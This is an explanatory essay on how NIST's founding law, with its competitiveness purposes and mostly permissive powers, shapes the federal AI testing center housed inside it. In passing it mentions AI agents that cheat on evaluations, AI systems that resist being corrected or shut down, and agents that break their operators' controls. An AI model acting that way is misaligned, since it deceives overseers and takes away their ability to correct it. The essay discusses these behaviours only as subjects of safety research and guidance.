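# How NIST's founding law shapes the AI safety body housed within it

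## NIST, its founding law and the AI center inside it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement laboratory. Its scientists keep the country's reference standards for mass, length, time and many other quantities, and its staff help companies agree on technical specifications. Since 2023 NIST has also housed a small center that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Congress has never given the center its own law, though several bills now would. When Congress rewrote NIST's founding law in 1988, it made the competitiveness of American industry a main aim, and it has given NIST almost no power to regulate anyone. If Congress makes the center a permanent part of NIST, the center might go on serving industry whatever its testers find, but the law might also protect its safety work from the next change of government.

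NIST ordinarily supplies the references that other people's measurements depend on, such as the weight shown on a grocery scale. A state or county inspector checks the scale with test weights, which a state laboratory has compared with more accurate ones, and the chain of comparisons leads back to the mass standards at NIST. The inspector can order a bad scale out of use under state law, but NIST has no such power because it only supplies the reference. The menu of NIST's website still lists calibration, time services and an Office of Weights and Measures. It also includes AI, in pages such as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), which appears between standards and transportation in the list of topics.

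NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce. The president appoints an Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology with the Senate's consent, and the Under Secretary serves as NIST's director, under a section of the US Code reproduced by GovInfo, the government's publishing service. Arvind Raman held both posts in August 2026, when NIST announced joint AI work with the Department of Energy. The next section of the Code, available in Counsel Stack's *Director; powers and duties; report; compensation*, requires the director to "report directly to the Secretary" of Commerce.

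The Commerce Department forecasts storms and takes the census, but it also promotes American exports and enforces trade laws so that American businesses can compete, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. NIST similarly says that it "promotes U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness" by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, repeats this standard description in its announcement of a joint project.

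### The center

The center tests the most capable AI models for abilities that could do serious damage, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, sometimes before they release a model, and they often reduce or remove the model's safeguards so that testers can see what it will do when it does not refuse. The center had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The executive branch created the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence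 (CAISSI). "The center" here means the same body under all three names.

"Super intelligence" in the center's latest name means AI in general, not the older sense of a machine that far surpasses human minds. The administration now uses the term this way, as on the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website. Slides from NIST (2025) describe the center as industry's main point of contact for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses almost the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center was still working inside NIST on 24 November 2026, when it asked for public comment on a draft it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help.

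### What kind of law NIST has, and what the center lacks

An organic statute is the law that creates an agency and sets out its purposes, functions and powers. NIST's is the Act of March 3, 1901, now chapter 7 of title 15 of the US Code. The source note in Justia's *Director; powers and duties; report; compensation* dates the act to 1901 and the section on the Under Secretary to January 2011. NIST's "founding law" therefore means the current text, including additions by several Congresses.

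Such a law can contain both operative provisions and purpose clauses. An operative provision creates a duty, a power or a prohibition. For example, "There shall be in the Department of Commerce an Under Secretary" creates an office that the president cannot abolish by decree. A purpose clause states what Congress wants the law to achieve but does not require or permit any particular act.

A pending House bill on the center, the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), contains both a broad aim and a specific deadline. Its long title states the aim of ensuring "continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. The title is not formally a purpose clause, but it works like one. The establishment clause in the amended text from the House Science Committee (2026) sets a deadline of 60 days after enactment. A court would recognize an official's failure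 to meet that deadline, but not a failure to ensure continued leadership.

A judge may still consult a purpose clause when an operative provision is unclear. But the clause probably has a larger effect inside the agency, where officials must choose among the many projects the law permits and defend their choices to the Secretary and to the members of Congress who control the budget.

The center has neither kind of provision of its own. When the executive creates a body by its own decision, the body relies on the host agency's existing legal authority, and a later president or Secretary can rename it, give it other work or close it in the same way. When Congress creates a body, only another act of Congress can legally abolish it. The executive can still leave it short of staff or its top post empty, but the law requires the executive to keep the body and carry out its statutory duties. Codification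 means giving a body that the executive created a basis in an act of Congress.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An appropriation pays for work, but it does not by itself oblige the next Secretary to keep the center open.

As of 1 December 2026, there is no sign of an enacted law establishing the center. The American Institute of Physics's tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists a committee's approval on 25 June as the last action on the House bill. A Senate bill with a section on the center, listed as S. 3952 in the records of the U.S. Congress, is also pending. On 24 November, House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill establishing the center before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's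 *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The annual defense bill, to which members often attach unrelated measures, was also unfinished. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still circulating text for it. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends lapses and has to be reintroduced.

### Safety, security and competitiveness

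People in this debate use "safety" and "security" loosely, sometimes interchangeably. Safety here means finding, reporting and helping to reduce serious harms from AI systems, regardless of who built the system or who gets hurt, even when the developer or the government would rather not hear about them. Security means protection from those who intend harm, such as hostile governments, criminals and terrorists. Competitiveness means benefit to American firms and American technological leadership, and a center oriented toward competitiveness tends to choose work that provides that benefit.

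Safety and security overlap. A test of whether an American model can help a novice make a pathogen serves both. Much of the current debate in Congress is about this overlap. A bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November 2026 would have government reviewers examine whether models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). But many possible harms involve no enemy. An AI agent might wipe a hospital's records by mistake, or a company might lose control of a system it is training. Those are safety problems, and a body that looked only for hostile actors could overlook them.

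Some security work also has little to do with safety. The center's listed tasks include assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries, the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international SI competition". It recently assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Such work can uncover real dangers, such as a hidden back door in a model that American companies use. It can also amount to comparing each country's leading models, which is closer to competitiveness. The center has a budget of around $10 million, so testing Chinese models leaves its staff less time to test American ones. Work on foreign threats can therefore displace safety work as easily as work on competitiveness can.

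The displacement of safety is not complete. The center's research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem that arises with models from any country. Officials also did not stop talking about "safety" when the center lost its first name. Shortly before the 2025 renaming, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people want somewhere to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?" He added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

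### Three claims about what the law does

People who worry about NIST hosting the AI center may be making any of three claims, and each would need a different remedy.

NIST's founding law may push the center toward competitiveness, even without an explicit order. A project that fits the agency's stated purposes is easier to defend at budget time than one that does not, and such small advantages could add up over the years. If so, the tilt should appear under presidents of both parties, since both governed under the same law, as well as in NIST's older programs and in the reasons officials give. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came close to giving such a reason when he told a House committee that the center should "focus on what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards. In the remarks MeriTalk reported, though, he appealed to NIST's skills and past work rather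 than its statute. The tilt could also come from the Department of Commerce, which exists in large part to help American business, whatever NIST's own law contained. If the law does push the center this way, the remedy would be to move the center elsewhere or give it purposes of its own that outrank NIST's.

The law may also leave safety work unprotected without steering the center in any direction. On this account, the center does safety work only as long as the people in charge want it, because no operative provision obliges anyone to continue. Serious safety work should then occur under sympathetic leaders and decline quickly under others. Officials should be able to let it decline without breaching a duty, missing a report to Congress or giving anyone grounds to sue. NIST programs that rest on specific statutory duties should survive changes of leadership better than programs that do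 not. If this explanation is right, the remedy is to write duties into law, and the choice of host matters less.

Alternatively, the law may matter little compared with the wishes of the president and the Secretary. NIST's slides about the 2025 change attribute it to the Secretary, acting "under the direction of President Trump". In October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It also reported that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarizes the report, which relies on unnamed officials. If the report is accurate, the center's legal place within NIST is a poor guide to who runs it. If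 the law does matter little, the center should change course whenever the president and the Secretary do, even against the text of a statute. Programs with firm legal duties should also change, through budget cuts, vacancies and narrow readings of the law, and testing bodies with quite different founding laws should shift in the same direction at the same time. Codification would then secure the center's existence but have little effect on its work.

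If the center changed direction while the law stayed the same, that would be evidence against the statute strongly steering it. The law could still have a weaker influence, making it easy to turn toward competitiveness and hard to turn toward safety without preventing either. Such a change would not show whether the law fails to protect safety or hardly matters at all, because both accounts predict it. Distinguishing them requires checking whether binding duties in other programs held when leaders wanted something else.

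People disagree about how much the center's work has changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the 2025 renaming as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the House bill, likewise said the center kept "many of the same functions" across the two administrations. Both had reason to stress continuity because they wanted the center to survive. A list of what the center tested and published before and after June 2025 is much better evidence of change or continuity than its names are.

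## What the founding law says about competitiveness and safety

Congress added competitiveness to NIST's founding law in 1988. The original law, *An Act To establish the National Bureau of Standards* (1901), mentioned neither competitiveness nor safety. Its first section only renamed an existing office of weights and measures. The second listed the bureau's duties: keeping the country's measurement standards, comparing the standards used in science, manufacturing and commerce with them, calibrating instruments, and determining physical constants and the properties of materials. The bureau would serve governments, schools, companies and individuals, with a staff of 14.

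The founders had foreign rivals to think about. In 1900 the old office still had to send many of its electrical instruments to the national laboratories of Germany and England for checking, according to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)*. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, describes the 1901 law as a response to "a major challenge to U.S. industrial competitiveness". But the department wrote that more than a century later, and the original act does not contain those words. Some of the history supports calling competitiveness NIST's original mission, but the text of the act does not.

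### The trade worries of the 1980s

Section 271 of title 15 remained a single sentence about the bureau's name until 23 August 1988, when President Ronald Reagan signed the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, which was mostly about trade. In *Velvet Fist in an Iron Glove*, the legal scholar Ronald Cass writes that the American trade balance began to slide from a modest surplus to a large deficit in the late 1970s, and that commentators blamed foreign barriers to American exports, among other causes. Congress argued over the remedy for three years. Reagan vetoed one version of the bill and signed its successor two months later.

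NIST grew out of concern about competition from Japan. American firms had invented the video-cassette recorder and the core components of fiber-optic technology, but Japanese firms had taken the lead in selling them. NIST's *New Directions* recounts that by the mid-1980s a stream of reports was warning that the United States was good at inventing things but bad at making and marketing them. Congress saw a government laboratory that already worked with manufacturers as part of the answer. It renamed the laboratory NIST, told it to help small manufacturers modernize, and created an Advanced Technology Program to encourage private investment in new technologies.

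The rest of *Public Law 100-418* (1988), a very large trade bill, used the same vocabulary. The purposes of its trade title, reproduced in a note in the U.S. Code, include negotiating trade agreements and strengthening trade laws. Even an education chapter required the Secretary of Education to collect information on programs that teach skills "needed to improve the competitiveness of American industry". NIST's purpose clause contains almost the same phrase, which was a stock phrase in the bill. Nothing in the rewritten section 271 suggests that its drafters saw any conflict between helping an industry and protecting the public from its products.

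NIST's leaders still took the change seriously. Ernest Ambler, the director at the time, welcomed "a direct, unambiguous charge to work closely with industry", and the agency's magazine called the changes probably the most important legislation for the agency since 1901 (NIST 1988). Ambler found this charge in the new list of functions rather than in the purposes. His reaction is early evidence that the law can push NIST toward industry without a lawsuit. But he also said that the agency had long worked with companies, so Congress endorsed an existing practice at least as much as it created a new one.

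### The findings and purposes

The current section 271, in the U.S. Code, begins with seven findings, six of which concern industry. These include the claims that the economy depends on "a strong manufacturing base", that good measurements help American companies compete in world markets, and that the government should maintain a laboratory that helps those companies use new technologies. The other, finding (a)(4), states that scientific progress, public safety and product compatibility "also depend on" precise measurement methods, standards and related technologies.

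The four purposes follow:

1. To rename the bureau and restructure it "to augment its unique ability to enhance the competitiveness of American industry". The same clause continues with "while maintaining its traditional function" as the lead national laboratory for measurements, calibrations and quality assurance, which support commerce, technological progress, better products and manufacturing, "and public safety".
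2. To assist private efforts to make money from advanced technology (the text has "capitalize on").
3. To advance promising research, through cooperation among industry, universities and government laboratories, that companies can turn to commercial use.
4. To promote shared risks, faster development and a pooling of skills, all to strengthen American manufacturing.

Competitiveness is the law's first substantive aim, and the second, third and fourth purposes develop it. Public safety comes last in a list within the first purpose. Congress wanted to "augment" NIST's help to industry, but only to keep "maintaining" the measurement work on which public safety partly depends.

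The section mentions public safety twice, both times as something that measurement supports. It does not tell NIST to protect the public. The 1988 issue of NIST's magazine contains an example of the difference. In January of that year, a steel oil tank near Pittsburgh split open and spilled nearly two million gallons of oil into a river. NIST investigated, traced the failure to a flaw three quarters of an inch wide in steel too brittle to stop the crack, and recommended a review of the relevant standards. Its findings could make other tanks safer, but only if standards bodies, tank owners or regulators acted on them.

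American courts have no general rule that an earlier purpose outweighs a later one, so the order of the list should not be read as a legal ranking. The words "while maintaining" also suggest that Congress expected both kinds of work to continue. However, the section is heavily weighted toward industry, and its source credits, which list only the acts of 1901 and 1988, show no amendment since. Congress later repealed the section that held the Advanced Technology Program, but the purposes it wrote alongside the program remain word for word.

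### Which functions cover AI testing

Section 272 sets out the work itself. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) lists 13 functions and 32 activities, and none of them mentions AI. Several are nonetheless broad enough for what the center does:

- NIST can develop methods for testing "materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems". An AI model is a system on any ordinary reading.
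- It can enter into contracts and cooperative research arrangements, which is an obvious basis for agreements that give testers access to a developer's models.
- It can advise government and industry on technical problems.
- It can do research on standards and test methods for computers, and on protecting the information in them.
- It can publish technical data that matter to industry or "to the general public" and that nobody else provides.
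- It can do anything similar that the director thinks appropriate.

All of these are permissions. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director, "is authorized" to perform the functions and "may" carry out the activities. Even NIST's oldest job, custody of the national standards of measurement, is one of the functions the Secretary "is authorized" to perform.

Section 272 authorizes "all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter", so the purposes in section 271 help to set the outer limit of what NIST may do. The mention of "public safety" in section 271, together with the wide list of functions, makes it hard to argue that testing whether a chatbot helps someone build a weapon has nothing to do with NIST's purposes. The center's safety testing is lawful, and NIST did not need to stretch the meaning of its statute to begin it.

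Congress has added to section 272 many times since 1988, mostly on cybersecurity and privacy. A 2017 addition strengthened the 1988 focus on competitiveness by authorizing the Secretary, acting through the director, to serve as the president's main adviser on standards policy "pertaining to the Nation's technological competitiveness and innovation ability". The section creates no similar role for advice on safety.

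### The AI section

The provision closest to the center's work is section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code, "Standards for artificial intelligence". Congress added it through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a division of the annual defense act that became law on 1 January 2021.

Section 278h-1 in the U.S. Code opens with a mission that NIST "shall" carry out. NIST must advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI. It must also support the development of a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems in use, technical standards that promote "trustworthy" AI, and standards for testing AI for bias. The word "competitiveness" does not appear in the section. Someone who read only this part of NIST's law would think the agency was concerned with whether AI systems deserve trust.

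The four mission duties mention bias but not safety. Safety appears in the list of supporting activities. The director "may" support research and voluntary standards, "which may include" the safety and robustness of AI systems, including assurance, verification, security, "control" and the ability to withstand attacks. The same list includes auditing methods and benchmarks for "safety assurance", as well as computer chips, data management and the use of AI in other sciences. Congress therefore made both the research and its coverage of safety optional. A 2022 amendment allowed, but did not require, the director to set up testbeds for studying how AI systems fail or come under attack.

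The section contains one firm order that names safety. Congress told the director to work on a voluntary risk management framework, due within two years of 1 January 2021, and to update it periodically. The framework "shall" establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, and Congress listed twelve: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification and interpretability. NIST may add others. The framework must also provide methods for assessing whether a system is trustworthy and for reducing risks, and it must not require anyone to use particular products.

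The wording of the clause on contracts for AI work makes American leadership relevant again, because it refers to the purposes "of this division". The Code's editors take that phrase to mean the whole 2020 act rather than NIST's own law. The act's purposes begin with continued American leadership in AI research and also include leading the world in trustworthy AI. A contract for safety research easily fits the aim of leading in trustworthy AI, and a contract for something purely commercial could fit the aim of leading in AI research.

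Congress authorized $64 million for the section in fiscal 2021, rising about 10 percent a year to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, and nothing after that. This kind of authorization sets out how much Congress may later appropriate, so its expiry did not cancel the duties. But supporters lost a figure they could cite when asking for money.

### What became of the framework

NIST published the framework Congress had ordered, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in January 2023, within weeks of the deadline. The framework organizes an institution's work on AI risk under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One of them is "safe", which means roughly that a system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on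 generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It lists easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of the risks.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but it did not ask NIST to remove safety. NIST could lawfully do much of this because the statute requires periodic updates but sets no interval and leaves most of the content open. It could not drop fairness and bias altogether, since both are on the statutory list.

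NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a fact sheet from the month before that plan, suggests that the statutory list has little influence on how the agency describes itself publicly. It describes the framework as voluntary and developed under a congressional mandate, claims that NIST "ensures that the U.S. is the undeniable leader in AI development", and promises to cultivate trust to improve "security, competitiveness, and quality of life". It does not contain the word "safety". The law had not changed, and NIST did not violate it by omitting the word.

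Developers and users of AI can ignore NIST's framework unless another law or a contract requires them to follow it. In May 2026, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a bill, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), that would impose this requirement on federal agencies. The bill would hardly be needed if the 2020 law already did so.

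### How courts read purposes

Judges can use a purpose clause to help interpret an unclear provision, but not to override a clear one. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), which concerned contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs had to reserve for firms owned by veterans. The provision began with a reference to the department's yearly contracting goals, and the department argued that it could stop reserving contracts once it had met them. The court unanimously held that the opening words announced an objective and could not change the plain meaning of the command that followed. It also repeated the rule that "shall" usually creates a requirement, while "may" implies discretion.

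The competitiveness purpose therefore does not excuse NIST from defining safety in its framework, and tasks the law says NIST "may" do remain optional despite the reference to "public safety". The purposes could matter for a vague term such as "control", which section 278h-1 does not define. A judge might have to decide whether it covers research on AI systems that resist being switched off, or only the more familiar engineering problem of keeping a machine within its operating limits. Section 271 would not settle the question, because a judge could find support in it for both helping industry and protecting the public. The surrounding words, "safety and robustness", would probably be more useful, and they favor the wider reading.

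Under another rule of interpretation, a specific provision prevails over a general one when the two conflict. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012), where a debtor had tried to use a broad clause of bankruptcy law to avoid the conditions in a narrower one. Section 278h-1 deals specifically with AI, so it would prevail over the general aims set in 1988. That should reassure people who fear that the word "competitiveness" makes safety work improper at NIST.

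The rule should not be very reassuring, though, because it only helps when two provisions conflict. Section 271 does not forbid research on AI safety, and section 278h-1 requires only what the framework needs. Both sections therefore allow an official to cut safety research to pay for something more commercial.

### Who could enforce a safety purpose

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency action and ask a court to compel action an agency has unlawfully withheld. Two unanimous Supreme Court decisions make it hard to use the act to save a research program.

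In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that judges could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a program that diagnosed and treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest. No statute mentioned the program, and the service paid for it from the lump sum that Congress appropriated each year for Indian health. Some eligible children sued after the service ended the program in 1985. The court reasoned that when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting its use by law, the agency decides how to divide the money. Congress can always add restrictions by statute, the court noted, but expectations in committee reports do not bind an agency, even if ignoring them may have political consequences.

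The center is in a similar position. Its appropriation of "up to" $10 million sets only a ceiling. Unless an appropriation act divides the money by subject, officials decide how much goes to biological risks, Chinese models or anything else. In one respect the center has a weaker claim than the children's program did, because it is harder to identify someone harmed by the end of a research project than a sick child harmed by the loss of a clinic.

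*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned a duty Congress had imposed on the Bureau of Land Management to manage certain lands without impairing their suitability as wilderness. Environmental groups argued that the bureau was failing to do so by allowing off-road vehicles there. The court accepted that the duty was mandatory but refused to compel the bureau to act, because a court can compel only discrete actions that the law requires. A broad aim that leaves the agency to choose the means does not qualify, since enforcing it would require judges to supervise the agency's daily work.

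The duty to "support the development of technical standards" is this broad. NIST must do something to meet it, but a judge could not easily say what, how much or by when. A duty with a deadline, like the 60-day one in the House bill, would be far easier to enforce.

Even a well-drafted duty can be enforced in court only if someone is eligible to sue. Federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. They usually reject grievances shared by everyone, such as the fear that a future AI system will escape human control. A company that had lost a contract might have a better chance, but it would be suing over its money rather than public safety.

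### An order to stop studying loss of control

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce orders the center to end all research on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. This hypothetical is a useful test because loss of control is plainly a safety issue, and researching it offers companies little immediate commercial benefit.

The purposes in section 271 do not forbid the order, because they mention public safety but impose no requirements. Section 272 does not forbid it either, because it lists only what the Secretary is authorized to do or may do. In section 278h-1, the closest terms are "safety" and "control", which appear in a list of research the director may support. The mission duties are mandatory, but NIST could meet them with work on other subjects. They also apply to NIST as a whole, so if staff elsewhere in the agency kept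 supporting AI standards, NIST would still comply even if the center did nothing.

Some other orders would run into firmer language.

| Order from the Secretary | Nearest provision | Verb | Does the text forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop research on loss of control | 278h-1(b)(1)(D), safety and control research | may | No |
| Close the AI testbeds | 278h-1(g), testbeds | may | No |
| End all NIST support for standards on AI bias | 278h-1(a)(4), mission | shall | Yes |
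| Take safety out of the risk framework | 278h-1(c)(2), list of traits | shall | Very probably |
| Tell Congress nothing about AI work | 278i(a), information for two committees | shall | Yes |

The last row is the most relevant to the invented order. Under section 278i, also in the U.S. Code, the director must keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" about all of NIST's activities. This arguably includes the end of a line of research, but the section sets no deadline or form, so a sentence in a routine briefing might be enough. From 2007, the director also had to send Congress a three-year plan for the agency and update it every year. Comparing one plan with the next would have made a dropped project easier to notice. Congress repealed that requirement in 2017.

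If the committees learned of the order, they could call the Secretary to a hearing or make the research a condition of the next appropriation. They could not have the order set aside just because it ignored a purpose in section 271. Neither a researcher at the center nor an outside group would have a better legal argument, for the reasons given in *Lincoln* and *Norton*.

The law doesn't protect the center's current priorities either. The next Secretary could lawfully restart the research on the first day in office and give it most of the center's budget. A Secretary could also tell the center to stop comparing American models with Chinese ones. If an American company challenged that decision in court by citing the word "competitiveness" in section 271, it would almost certainly lose.

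## What it means that NIST is not a regulator

Courts can rarely force NIST to do safety research, and NIST can rarely force a company to do anything. NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. That word does not appear in section 272 of the U.S. Code, which lists NIST's functions, and the section contains no general ban on regulating either. The description is accurate because of what Congress left out. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and Congress has not given NIST any general power to make rules for private firms, inspect them or fine them. (NIST can issue subpoenas when it investigates building failures, which is a rare exception.)

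Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that car safety works differently. Staff of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Manufacturers cannot legally sell new cars that fail those standards. The center can also run tests and, when its superiors allow it, publish the results, but a developer can still sell a model that does badly on every test.

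Section 272 contains one narrow ban. In 2014 Congress authorized NIST to support voluntary standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. It added that the director "shall not prescribe or otherwise require" particular solutions or products, or a particular way of designing them. The ban covers only that program. NIST cannot regulate in its other work because no law authorizes it to, so Congress could give the center a regulatory power without repealing anything in the section. Some of the pending bills would instead add a ban written for the center.

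### What NIST can do

Under *Title 15, §273* of the U.S. Code, NIST may work for governments, scientific societies, schools, companies and individuals whose activities require standards. These groups resemble customers, and NIST measures things for them. It also publishes methods and data, holds workshops, and signs research agreements "on such terms as it may determine appropriate".

In 2022 Congress added "other transactions", flexible contracts that are exempt from many federal purchasing rules, to the agreements NIST may sign. The Secretary of Commerce must report to four congressional committees every year on how NIST has used them and why it needed to. If the center ran its testing agreements this way, Congress would get a regular account of them.

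The center's guidance on AI incidents is typical of what NIST publishes. On 16 October 2026, the center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for developers on cases where an AI agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that break its operator's controls. For example, operators should limit each agent's network access and resume a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Members of a consortium that NIST convenes gave feedback, and NIST calls the result a "voluntary document", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

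NIST's work can bind federal agencies directly. Under a separate law, section 11331 of title 40, NIST drafts security standards for the government's computer systems, called Federal Information Processing Standards, and the Secretary of Commerce can make them "compulsory and binding". One of them, from 2001, specifies an encryption method that now protects much of the world's internet traffic. Private companies may ignore the standards in their own business, but they have to follow them to sell encryption products to the government. National security systems have separate rules.

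The center could, in principle, draft a standard of this kind on how agencies must secure AI agents that can open government files. The Secretary could decline to approve it, but once approved, it would bind civilian agencies. It would not cover a developer's training runs or products sold only to the public.

### How voluntary standards become binding

Many of NIST's voluntary documents become binding because someone with legal power adopts them. For instance, NIST publishes a handbook of specifications for grocery scales, fuel pumps and taximeters, and most states have written it into their law.

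The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996, made this kind of borrowing federal policy. Section 12(d) requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. These bodies are mostly private organizations in which companies, officials and other experts agree on specifications. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the White House budget office. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has written an engineering society's code for boilers and pressure vessels into its rules, so nuclear plant owners must follow it.

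The 1995 act gives NIST itself less influence than one might expect, because it favors standards from consensus bodies, and a document that the center writes alone does not qualify. The act added two coordinating functions to section 272: helping agencies use private standards, and reducing duplication in how governments check that products meet them. The center's test methods would benefit most from the act if a consensus body adopted them first. Developers can take part in those bodies, so they could try to soften a test they disliked.

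A contract can have the same effect more quickly. The Defense Department requires contractors that hold certain unclassified military information to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a catalog of security requirements. The Justice Department, rather than NIST, has enforced those requirements. In March 2025 it announced that MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet its cybersecurity obligations. The company had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its use of the NIST requirements, but a consultant later put the score at minus 142.

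State legislators have tried something similar with NIST's AI risk framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies that used AI for important decisions about consumers to take "reasonable care". A company could show reasonable care by running a risk program consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

Nobody found out how well this would work, because Colorado repealed the law before its main duties took effect. The governor signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, and the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the old one's duty of care, required risk programs and legal defenses, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*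 explains.

Texas law rewards companies for following NIST's guidance. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, provides for civil penalties, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. Among other things, it prohibits AI systems deliberately designed to encourage self-harm or crime. A company that discovers a violation through internal review has a defense if it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, the companion document from July 2024. Complying with another recognized risk framework also qualifies.

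The phrase "most recent version" gives NIST some influence over liability in Texas. If NIST rewrites the profile, the conditions for the defense change without a vote in the Texas legislature. An administration could therefore make the defense easier to claim by loosening the profile, but it would have less success making it harder to claim, since companies could switch to another framework.

### The 2014 limit on regulatory use

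A company may worry that secrets it shares with a government laboratory will reach a regulator. Congress addressed this in the same 2014 amendment on cyber risks, which bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information shared with NIST for its critical infrastructure work "to regulate the activity of any entity". Because the ban covers any entity, a regulator also could not use one power company's disclosure against another. Congress left existing reporting duties in place, so a company cannot shield information it already owes a regulator by giving NIST a copy.

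Companies give NIST access that they could lawfully refuse, and in return the government promises not to use what it learns to regulate. NIST therefore gets information about weaknesses that companies would otherwise have good reason to hide.

The statutory promise probably does not cover most of the center's work, though, because it applies only to information that people share for the cybersecurity standards described in subsection (c)(15). A model that a developer supplies for tests related to biological weapons has nothing to do with those standards. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid is more closely related to them, but the developer would still be sharing the model for the center to measure, not to help write standards for grid operators.

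The October practices call for developers to report incidents and near-misses to the center and the NSA, and the protection for those reports is similarly uncertain. Other laws protect trade secrets from publication, but a regulator can often use information that the public never sees. The center could promise more protection in its agreements with developers, but a promise from NIST probably would not bind a state attorney general.

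### The testing agreements

The center signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Under memoranda of understanding, OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after their release. The center and the companies would also study how to measure the models' abilities and risks and reduce those risks. The center planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

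On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These also provide for joint research and for testing before and after release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists the benefits as including "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding in government of international competition in AI.

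NIST has not announced any penalty for a developer that declines to cooperate. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, describes the companies as taking part "on a voluntary basis". A developer could therefore withhold a model, supply it too late for thorough testing, or leave its safeguards switched on. It could also release the model without fixing the problems testers found. The agreements may contain firmer commitments, but neither announcement mentions any.

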